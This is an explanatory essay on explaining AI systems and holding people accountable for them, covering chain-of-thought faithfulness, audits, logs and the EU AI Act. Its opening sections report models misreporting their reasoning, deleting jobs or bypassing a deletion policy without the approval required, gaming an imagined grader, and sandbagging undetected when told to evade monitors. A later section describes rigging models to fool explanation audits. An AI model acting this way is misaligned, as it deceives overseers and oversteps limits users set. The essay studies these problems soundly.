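Users who read only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress their acknowledgement of the hint. But part of the gap may simply be due to the prompt, which told the models to select exactly one answer and so invited a short reply.

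### Is an omission the same as a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. When the three small models they tested switched answers, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had influenced it despite omitting the hint, rather than merely justifying a decision already made. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% in one.

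They also generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several responses would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance came close to 90% with 16 responses for one model but stayed below 50% for the others. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with more responses as evidence that models often leave the hint out because they compress their reasoning. This inference is weaker than the first one, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses will mention it at least once in 16 about 89% of the time, whatever the reason for the omissions. A user also normally gets only one response.

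How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A student learning to solve the problem may not need to hear about the professor. But the professor is the reason the model gave a wrong answer, so an explanation that omits him is useless to an auditor investigating the error, even if every sentence in it influenced the result.

Written reasoning can also help catch dangerous behaviour even when it is incomplete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text and whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The paper treats faithfulness as a separate property, since a model could write a clear and sufficient argument that it did not use.

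Hint tests may make written reasoning look less useful for monitoring than it is. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that faithfulness tests typically use simple questions and don't separate a model's tendency to write out its reasoning from its need to do so. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to plan a long cyberattack without notes that a monitor could read.

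### What developers reported in 2026

Developers also check the written reasoning of their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company's report on its tests of the model, describes training examples in which the model claimed an analysis that did not appear in its reasoning. In a visual puzzle about a folded cube, its reasoning was little more than a guess that the usual answer to such puzzles is B, but its reply to the user explained how the diagonals had to meet at the edges. More rarely, the final answer differed from the one in the reasoning. In one example, the model repeatedly settled on a score of 0.85 in its reasoning, then gave the user 0.82.

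The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude models would continue work that was already sabotaging safety research. It found that the model's reasoning didn't match its output in 1.6% of cases for Opus 5, 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 15.6% for Mythos 5. These figures aren't comparable with Young's, which measure whether the reasoning includes the cause of the output. The institute also warned that the models can tell its tests from real use when prompted to, so they may behave differently in real use.

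A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals what went wrong. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, a system message required fresh confirmation from the user before any deletion. In its reasoning, the model quoted this rule but treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient, and it deleted 120 jobs. Anyone reading that reasoning could easily identify the faulty step.

Other reports suggest that a model's chain of thought may be becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text,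 but concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, reports something similar. The model was among the most capable the company had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing hidden tasks, which Anthropic calls "weak evidence" that it may be harder to monitor. Both companies' findings mainly concern what the models can do in tests designed to elicit these abilities. They do not show that the models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

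The choice of judge is a further weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic assessment, notes that most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to Opus 5, since Anthropic used Claude models to conduct its behavioural audit and judge the results.

### Looking inside the model

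Researchers can examine the numbers inside a model while it runs instead of relying on its written reasoning. Anthropic did this for Opus 5 with a tool that translates the numbers into short English descriptions. In one test, the model had to audit expenses and noticed that two rules penalised the same receipt. In its written reasoning, it proposed including both charges with a note about the overlap. At the same point, the tool's descriptions referred to a grader who might be lenient, although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final answer double-counted the receipt and left out the note.

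In another test, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a database. In its written reasoning, the model considered using a workaround or asking the user to delete the rows. Just before the model used the workaround, the tool's descriptions mentioned the user's approval, which the user had never given.

These are useful leads for an investigator, but the descriptions need testing too. The tool that writes them is itself a learned system and could produce plausible but wrong descriptions. Finding a representation also doesn't prove that it caused the action. Researchers would have to suppress or change it and check whether the action changes to establish that. Anthropic mostly examined conversations that its monitors had flagged, from an early version of the model, so we can't tell from these examples how often such gaps occur in the released version.

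### Should high-stakes systems be simple enough to read?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that important decisions should not depend on after-the-fact explanations. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which ones.

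Rudin also argues that readable models can be as accurate as unreadable ones, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or number of past offences. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS can use more than 100 pieces of information about a person, but a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted arrests about as accurately. One of its rules predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences, so a defendant can check whether the court has the number right. Another predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20, which many people would find unfair and can object to because the rule is readable.

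Rudin expects such models to exist for many problems because many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

One reply is that models described as readable are often hard to understand. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a linear model with thousands of inputs, or heavily processed ones, may be no easier to understand than a compact neural network. Another reply is that accuracy matters more than understanding. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. That argument depends on testing a system where people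 will use it, because the developer's own figures may not hold there, as they did not for the Epic sepsis model.

The most serious limit on Rudin's proposal is that readable rules work poorly for images and language. Nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises pedestrians as well as a neural network does. Rudin and others have built networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as a bird's beak with beaks from the training set, but the network still calculates what counts as similar.

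Rudin's case seems strong for loans or parole, where the inputs are few and meaningful and anyone with the data can compare a simple model with a complicated one. It would be reasonable to require the seller of a black box to show that it is more accurate than the best simple alternative. That comparison would not show whether people make better decisions with a readable model.

### Explaining what a robot did

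A robot can combine a basic safety filter, which is simple enough to explain completely, with a neural network that interprets camera images. If an operator asks why the arm slowed down, the engineer can point to the distance from the obstacle and the speed limit at that distance. But if the network estimated the distance, the filter's rule can't explain an error in that estimate.

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, observe that most research on explainability concerns a single model, whereas a self-driving car has several interacting parts that detect its surroundings, work out its location, plan a path and control its wheels and brakes. Each part can have a correct explanation even when the car does something terrible. "The car pulled over because its software had classified the crash as a side impact" is a true account of the Cruise robotaxi's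 planning, but it leaves out that the classification was wrong and that a woman was under the car.

An engineer therefore has to explain each stage and find out which one caused the failure. For example, a warehouse robot might drop a crate beside a shelf after its vision system located the shelf 20 centimetres too far to the left, its planner chose a sensible path to that position, and its arm followed the path to within 2 millimetres. The engineer can replay the recorded run in a simulator, correcting only the shelf position. If the crate now lands on the shelf, the vision error was enough to explain the failure. If the crate still falls, the engineer can correct the next stage and try again. This works only if the robot recorded the output of each stage with accurate timestamps.

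A vision-language-action policy goes directly from images to movements, so it may have no recorded shelf position to correct. Engineers can still test an explanation of its behaviour by changing the inputs. In the LIBERO-PRO tests, an arm moved almost as usual when its instruction was random letters. If its software had generated the message "I am picking up the bottle because you asked for it", that would have sounded right, but the test would have shown it to be false.

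Omeiza and colleagues divide the people who need explanations of a self-driving car into end users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. Accident investigators also need records they can check. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this with the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, and nobody else sees it. Investigators would have to rely heavily on the car's data. Time-stamped sensor readings and motor commands would be better evidence than a summary the car's software wrote afterwards, because the summary could leave out the cause.

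## What does it take to hold someone to account for an AI system?

A time-stamped record can help investigators find out why a robot hit someone. It doesn't make anybody answer for the collision.

"Accountability" has many meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Much research follows the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens. In his *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an actor must explain itself to a forum, which can question and judge the actor, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliamentary committee or a professional body.

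Bovens found three recurring reasons for wanting accountability in government: it lets citizens control what officials do, prevents concentrations of power and makes public bodies learn from mistakes. The last reason applies to AI companies too, since a public inquiry into one company's failure also shows its competitors what regulators expect.

### A missed case of sepsis, step by step

Suppose a patient dies of sepsis in a hospital that uses Epic's prediction model, and the family wants to know why the model never raised an alert.

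The family first needs an actor who must answer for what happened and a forum that can demand that answer. Epic built the model, the hospital bought it and chose the alert threshold, and a doctor may have seen a low score and moved on to another patient. Each can blame the others. The hospital may keep its internal review private, and Epic's contract is with the hospital, so the family may have no forum except a court.

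The hospital then has to give an account of what happened, including the patient's scores, the threshold and the version of the model in use that night. If it stored only the alerts, it has no record for a patient who never triggered one.

Next, the forum has to be able to challenge that account. A review board that knew only Epic's own performance figures might blame the death on bad luck. If it had also read the Michigan study, in which the model did much worse, it could ask whether anyone had tested the model on the hospital's own patients.

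The board needs a standard to judge anyone against. One missed case doesn't show that anyone was careless, since doctors also miss cases without a model. If nobody decided in advance how many missed cases were too many, the board has to invent a standard after the death.

Finally, the forum needs power over the actor. The hospital's board can switch off the model, but it can't make Epic change the model for other hospitals. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from research on public services: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that the failure won't happen again. Nothing can correct a death, and a guarantee that covers other hospitals would need Epic's cooperation.

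Accountability can also make people too careful. Cranefield and Oren cite research finding that people who expect to answer for their actions become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. For example, after a lawsuit, a hospital might abandon a model that had been helping other patients get antibiotics sooner.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four reasons why accountability often fails for software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

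**Many hands.** When many people contribute to a system, it can be hard to find one who both caused the harm and was at fault. One example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Software errors, the lack of hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and the manufacturer's slow response to injury reports all contributed. The problem now extends across companies. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) points out that companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model may bear responsibility for failures despite having little control over the model.

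Programmers expect any large program to have bugs, so a company can present a harmful one as unavoidable. But the expectation of bugs doesn't excuse one that ordinary testing would have caught. Developers of language models can likewise make preventable errors seem unavoidable by calling them "hallucinations".

A bank clerk may blame the computer for refusing a customer's loan, even though people chose the software and its approval threshold.

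**Ownership without liability.** Software companies claimed strong property rights over their programs, while their licences disclaimed responsibility for any harm the programs caused. A supplier can still have much more power over its customers than they have over it. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Belo could appeal only through an online form.

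Nissenbaum proposed a standard of care for software, which would let a forum distinguish carelessness from bad luck. She also proposed strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm even if nobody can prove fault. But she kept liability separate from accountability, because a company can pay a victim without explaining anything.

### Do learning machines leave a responsibility gap?

Nissenbaum's barriers make responsible people hard to find. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that for machines that learn, there may be nobody to find. His argument runs roughly as follows:

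- It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
- A machine that learns during use can change its behaviour in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict.
- So neither has enough control to be fairly responsible for what the machine does, and the machine cannot take their place.

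Suppose a hospital delivery robot that learns faster routes as it works starts cutting a corner beside a ward door and knocks over a patient. Nobody programmed it to cut that corner, and nobody at the hospital knew it had started to.

Many deployed models do not learn after release, so this argument does not strictly apply to them. But their developers often cannot predict their outputs either, so the problem remains.

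Matthias seems to require too much prediction. A dog owner can't predict which child her dog will bite, but if she knows that it bites, she can keep it on a lead. Similarly, the robot's manufacturer could have predicted that a robot rewarded for speed would take unsafe shortcuts, even though it couldn't have predicted this accident. It could have limited the robot's speed near doors or required someone to approve each new route. The manufacturer is responsible for taking neither precaution, even though it didn't choose the route.

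In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps and argue that learning is only one cause, alongside organisational and legal ones. The last column of the table applies their distinction to the hospital robot.

| Gap | What is missing | What might narrow it for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Evidence of what the designers could have foreseen |
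| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain the action to those it affected | An explanation that the patient can understand |
| Public accountability | Somebody who has to answer to a public forum | Logs, and a regulator with power to demand them |
| Active responsibility | Somebody who takes charge of preventing harm | A named person who reviews new routes |

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that people decide how to distribute responsibility for complex technology, so a responsibility gap isn't inevitable. For example, a hospital and a robot's manufacturer could agree before deployment that the manufacturer will explain and pay for any accident caused by a route the robot learned. That would close the public accountability gap even if the robot's behavior was unpredictable.

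An agreement of this kind can't make anyone culpable. Sometimes a company takes every reasonable precaution and its robot still hurts somebody. Matthias's gap remains in such cases, but it matters much less if somebody still has to explain the accident, compensate the victim and fix the robot. Assigning duties in advance works badly when the people assigned them lack the time, information or authority to carry them out, which is a particular risk for robot operators.

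### Can a software agent be accountable?

Cranefield and Oren suggest that software agents could take part in accountability relationships. They ask what an agent would need in order to give accounts of its actions, demand accounts from other agents and change its behaviour as a result.

Suppose the delivery robot brings medicine late, and an agent that schedules the ward's work asks why. The robot replies that a bed blocked the corridor. The scheduling agent checks this with the agent that tracks beds, accepts the excuse and sends the robot an alternative route. This exchange contains all of Bovens's steps, and it could correct small failures faster than a committee would.

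Consequences are the hardest part of accountability to reproduce in an AI system. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. That works only if its developers have designed it to treat sanctions as something to avoid. An agent's account may also be unreliable. A language model's written reasoning often omits the real cause of its answer, and an agent that can lose privileges for a bad account has an incentive to give a misleading one.

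In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant make a related objection to giving AI systems legal personality. Companies could use these legal persons to avoid liability, and victims would have little recourse against a machine with no assets. Cranefield and Oren's proposal doesn't go that far, since they set aside accountability within the organisations that develop and deploy AI. It could improve how agents work together, and the agents' exchanges could provide evidence for an investigation, but the patient in the corridor would still need a person or company to answer to her.

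### Names, logs and recorders

The simplest tool is a list, made before deployment, of the people who approve software updates, may stop the system, receive incident reports and must inform the regulator. An agreed contact might have noticed OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal sooner. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a night-shift supervisor who needs a manager's permission to stop a robot can't really oversee it.

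A decision log records what the system did and the information it used. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes one such log, TRACE. In one test, a robot detected a worker 1.5 metres away and chose to stop, and the log recorded the action and the reason. An investigator can compare this entry with the sensor readings. The paper claims that these logs satisfy the AI Act's logging requirement, but that is the developers' own assessment, and a regulator might want something different.

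Storage limits how much a log can contain. If a robot records 100 four-byte measurements 100 times a second, it produces about 3.5 gigabytes a day. Video at 5 megabits per second adds 54 gigabytes a day. A 64-gigabyte recorder could hold about 18 days of measurements, but little more than one day if it also stored video. Video may also show patients or workers who never agreed to be filmed. A sensible compromise is to keep measurements for months and overwrite video after a few hours unless the robot brakes hard, hits something or receives a stop command.

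The owner of a log may want to alter it after an accident. To make changes detectable, each entry can store a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If somebody changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. But an owner who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash, so a regulator or insurer has to hold a recent hash that the owner can't change. People still have to decide who checks the log. *ARC* (2026), which proposes verifiable digital credentials for autonomous robots, leaves a similar question open, namely who would be allowed to issue, suspend, revoke and audit them.

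In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. Aircraft recorders are valuable largely because air accident investigators have the skills and legal powers to use them. A robot's recorder would need similar investigators, and a care home whose robot has injured a resident may not have access to any.

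Even a perfect software record may not show the cause of a physical accident. Yang and colleagues list hardware auditability as a requirement with no counterpart in purely digital AI. A log may show that the robot sent the brake command at the right moment, but someone has to take the brakes apart to find a worn pad.

IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard from an engineering association, helps developers decide how much information to provide and to whom. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses in court. For users, level 1 requires basic information about how the system works. At level 3, a user can ask the robot why it just did something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. A robot could score 4 for users and 1 for accident investigators if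 it answered questions fluently but kept poor records. The levels measure the kind of information available, so a high level doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

### Internal and independent audits

Somebody has to examine this evidence, and in an internal audit the company's own staff do it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) argues for auditing throughout development, when auditors can see design documents and problems are still easy to fix. But internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, and the company can keep their findings secret. Independent auditors are freer to criticise but usually have less access.

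According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine how the company's agents had breached Hugging Face. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The researchers could still discover a lot, but the company under investigation had considerable influence over what they asked and what the public could read.

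To find out how much access an audit needs, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. What helped most depended on the task:

- When auditors estimated whether classifiers treated two groups differently, more queries and computing capacity helped more than access to the internals.
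- When they had to detect whether a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input, access to the internals was decisive.
- When they had to detect lies by four large language models, seeing one internal layer was crucial, while extra queries and capacity helped modestly.

A developer that wants to protect its trade secrets could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries instead of internal access. More queries are a poor substitute when the auditor suspects manipulation, and a developer that manipulates evidence also has a motive to refuse access. The experiments are a limited guide to real audits because the auditors learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have, and the classifiers in the first two tasks were small ones the researchers trained themselves.

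Auditors also have to test for faults at the level where they occur. Davis and colleagues describe this as a condition for audits in aerospace, along with independent external auditors and a traceable process under a standard. If the danger lies in how an aircraft's sensors and control software interact, testing each alone is not enough. The Cruise robotaxi would have needed the same kind of audit, since its mistaken classification became dangerous when it triggered a pull-over.

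AI auditing is much less mature. Davis and colleagues found 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to the whole system. Nearly two-thirds proposed a method instead of applying an existing one, and only four (6.9%) covered robots. Their search ended in November 2024, so there are probably more documents by now.

A newer example is the audit in *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026), developed for robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. The robots use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The audit turns legal duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release into specific criteria for different stages of the robot's life. It had to deal with the difference between simulated and real ducts, a control policy that people could not easily interpret, and responsibility divided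 among several organisations.

Lucaj and colleagues found that auditing helped with compliance and improved the system when it began early. Existing auditing methods were insufficient because they were designed mostly for software that does not control a physical body, and evidence from simulation does not guarantee safety in the real world. The study covers one case, and the team validated its own framework, so another team should try it on a different robot.

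### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes duties on providers, its word for developers, of "high-risk" systems. Five of its articles correspond roughly to the four properties.

| Article | What it requires | Property it mainly serves | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A process for finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life | Safety | An agreed limit on acceptable risk |
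| 12 | Automatic recording of events | Accountability | An outsider who examines the records |
| 13 | Instructions, and enough information for deployers to interpret outputs | Explainability | An explanation for the person affected |
| 14 | Design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | Safety | An operator with enough time to react |
| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Robustness | A test method and a pass mark |

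The correspondence is loose. Article 14 also depends on explainability, since people have to interpret an output before they can sensibly override it. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts 12 requirements in that article and classifies eight as concerning AI-specific risks, such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It finds that Articles 9 and 12 deal mostly with process and documents, while Articles 13, 14 and 15 deal more directly with how the system behaves. A company could therefore have excellent paperwork under Articles 9 and 12 while its robot falls short of Article 15.

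These five articles alone would give a forum information but no power. Other parts of the Act supply the rest of Bovens's accountability relationship, for example by empowering national authorities to investigate and impose fines. For some high-risk uses, Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit assessment or recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI embedded in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing association. That is 12 months later than the original date, according to *Digital Omnibus on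 AI*, a guide to the changes.

Many robots will fall outside these articles even then. Working near people, or in healthcare, is not enough to make a robot high-risk, as *ARC* points out, although *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* treats autonomous workplace robots as high-risk. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of the Act's first annex, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few articles apply to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a Section B product, and Articles 9 to 15 are not among them. Some summaries, including one in the National Law Review, still list machinery with the other embedded products.

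A factory robot arm will therefore probably not have to meet Articles 9 to 15 directly, although machinery rules may impose similar duties. The same seems likely for the ventilation robots if they count as machinery. Parts of the audit by Lucaj and colleagues would then be good practice instead of direct legal requirements. A robot could still fall under the articles because of how it is used, for example if its software also rated the performance of the people working beside it. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, written before the change, argued that the Machinery Regulation provides a necessary minimum of safety but leaves open wider questions about robots in society. Accountability and explainability may get less attention because of the change.

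The position of surgical robots is less clear because they are medical devices. In June 2026, the law firm Sidley noted in *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* that the reforms left unresolved how the EU would regulate AI in these devices in practice. The amended Act allows the European Commission to limit some of the Act's duties where a product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies, which leaves manufacturers a year to adapt before the duties begin.

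Companies also lack an agreed way to show that they comply. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took a facial emotion recognition system through a complete self-certification, using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. This led them to improve the system's accuracy, reliability and fairness across demographic groups. They concluded that self-certification was useful preparation but could not replace the harmonised European standards, which are still incomplete. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) offers another starting point. It matches the Act's duties to technical and organisational checks and tries them on a system in the car industry.

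NIST's framework covers many of the same topics but has no legal force. It organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The "govern" function includes documenting who is responsible for AI risks and having executives take responsibility for decisions about them. A company can adopt the framework now, for any robot, without waiting for 2027 or working out which annex applies. It can also skip the difficult parts, because NIST does not inspect or fine companies. The framework can prepare an actor to give a good account, but nobody can demand that account until a customer writes the framework into a contract or a legislature writes it into law.

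## How do the four properties depend on one another, and where do they conflict?

A property is necessary for another if the second is impossible without the first, and sufficient if the first guarantees the second. One counterexample disproves either kind of claim, and every claim in this table has a counterexample.

| Claim | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A safe system must be robust | A hospital cart stops whenever its camera image is unclear. On wet, shiny floors it rarely finishes a delivery, but it always stops where it blocks nobody |
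| A robust system is safe | A crop sprayer with a wrong setting applies ten times the legal dose of pesticide, accurately, in rain, dust and darkness |
| A safe system must be explainable | A neural network that nobody understands controls a soft gripper too weak to bruise a finger |
| An explainable system is safe | Anyone can explain how a circular saw works |
| Accountability requires an explainable system | A company can't explain why its neural network flew a drone into a greenhouse, but it has to justify to a regulator why it flew there after so little testing |
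| Someone is accountable for every explainable system | A housing office ranks applicants with a points table on its wall. Local staff say head office is responsible for the table, and head office says local staff are |
| If a company is accountable, its system is safe | A tram operator answers to a public inquiry for every collision and pays the victims, but its old brakes keep failing |

### Partial dependence

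Some properties depend on part of another. Safety, for example, requires safeguards that are robust under all the conditions the safety claim covers, though the rest of the system can be fragile. A hospital delivery cart can fail to make deliveries and still be safe, but its stopping function has to work. If reflections from a wet floor make a blocked corridor look clear to its sensors, the cart will drive into whoever is there.

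Late data is one such condition. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops shields, which are programs that block unsafe actions, for systems whose observations arrive late. Suppose a car's shield receives a pedestrian's position 0.4 seconds late. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, she could be up to 0.6 metres from that position in any direction. The shield has to allow for every place she could be, so the car will sometimes brake for a pedestrian who has walked away from its path.

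Greater robustness can also make a system more dangerous. A sprayer that clogged in dusty weather would have spread less pesticide.

Explainability helps with safety when a danger is hard to see. In 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Yang and colleagues, investigators found that the software had classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it never had a stable prediction of her path. That explanation pointed to a specific repair, keeping the earlier movements when the label changes. Investigators reconstructed the failure from perception data the car had stored, rather than from an explanation the software produced.

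Engineers can also use logs to check a robot's explanations. Yang and colleagues propose measuring how often a robot's stated reason for an intervention matches the trigger recorded in its log. If a robot explains 200 stops and 170 of the explanations match the log, it scores 0.85. The other 30 explanations could lead an engineer to inspect the wrong part.

Liability can require even less explanation than accountability. Under strict liability, the greenhouse's owner would have to show that the drone caused the damage, but not why the network output that path. If the owner had to prove carelessness instead, an explanation of the flight might decide the case.

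Simple, cautious technology does not guarantee accountability either. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviews 93 AI systems for care, 24 of which had no identifiable governance mechanism or were described in too little detail to tell. The share was 30% among the 67 technically conservative systems and 15% among the other 26. With so few systems in the smaller group, the difference could be due to chance. Some of the systems may have had governance that the researchers didn't describe.

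### Does accountability presuppose transparency?

NIST's statement that "accountability presupposes transparency" is true of only some kinds of transparency. A forum cannot judge conduct it knows nothing about, but it can have the information without the public ever seeing it. In CK's credit case, for example, a court could examine alleged trade secrets that CK might never see.

The information also has to be relevant. NIST's idea of transparency ranges from training data and the model's structure to who made deployment decisions and when. A regulator investigating the drone crash would mostly need to know who approved the flight, what test results they had seen and what they did about earlier faults. Publishing the network's internal numbers would not provide this information.

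A forum can demand most records after an accident if the company has kept them, but it first has to know that something happened. Services Australia couldn't question OpenAI about the Medicare portal while the agency was unaware of the breach. Accountability therefore requires that the forum learn of the incident and be able to obtain reliable records of the conduct behind it, but it does not require a public explanation of the model.

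Accountability can also produce transparency. NHTSA's legal powers, for instance, let it require Cruise to report how many miles its cars had driven.

Researchers sometimes treat accountability and transparency as almost the same. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, catalogue ten interactions between properties such as robustness, privacy and explainability. They leave out accountability because it is hard to quantify and closely associated with transparency, which they describe as a necessary component of accountability. Their catalogue therefore can't show how often accountability conflicts with the other properties.

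Cano Córdoba discusses transparency and accountability together because his method of analysing an agent's behaviour serves both. The method compares the agent's choices with the best and worst it could have made. Suppose a car's driving gave it a 70% chance of a collision, when the most careful driving would have given it a 10% chance and the most reckless 90%. Its "intention quotient" towards the collision is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75. A value that high would be a good reason to investigate how the developer trained the car, but it wouldn't establish which person or company is accountable for the training.

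### Explanations that developers can manipulate

A duty to explain can give a company a reason to produce false explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how a developer could do this. Both explanation methods rely on artificial inputs, and a model can learn to recognise the unrealistic ones, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. It then discriminates in real cases but not in artificial ones, so the explanation describes only its non-discriminatory behaviour. Volkswagen used a similar trick when it programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests.

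In tests on the COMPAS reoffending data, the rigged model decided by race alone, but the explanations presented irrelevant features as the most important.

Detection has since improved. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the attack and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that were substantially better at revealing bias. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and reported that a measure called AXE always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. A developer who knew about these checks might still be able to design a model that evades them.

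*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also reviews theoretical limits on explanations. One proof shows that a company can pass off an unfair model as fair, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model. Another shows that, under natural assumptions, an explanation method can't always distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. The review still describes such explanations as useful in audits. But, as in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, an auditor who suspects deception needs access to the model itself.

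### Disclosure that helps attackers

Sanderson and colleagues point out that people can exploit what a developer discloses about a system. If a company publishes its delivery robot's vision model, an attacker can test thousands of sticker designs on a home computer and take only the best one to the street. Without the model, the attacker would have to test them on passing robots, which is slower and easier to notice. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because some attacks need only the system's outputs. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest researchers to find the weakness first.

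This conflict is mostly between robustness and publication, and it need not reduce accountability. Sanderson and colleagues advise designers to consider who should receive information about a system, and how much. The robot company could publish its crash figures and test results and show the vision model only to an auditor.

### Safety limits and availability

Safety limits often reduce how much work a robot can do. In the earlier example of a worker walking towards a robot arm, the robot had to detect her at least 0.89 metres away. If it took 0.3 seconds to react instead of 0.1, that distance would grow to 1.41 metres. The factory would then need more floor space, or the arm would stop more often as people passed.

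In an example by Yang and colleagues, a robot attempts 25,000 tasks a year, and each completed task costs 1.24 in arbitrary currency units. If extra stops cut the attempts to 20,000 and the other figures stayed the same, each completed task would cost about 1.52.

A manager could recover that money by loosening the limit, and might see no harm for years. Yang and colleagues therefore propose that relaxing a safety threshold should require a recorded decision by whoever accepts the remaining risk. Tightening one would require at most an assessment of how it affects operations. This accountability can protect safety from commercial pressure.

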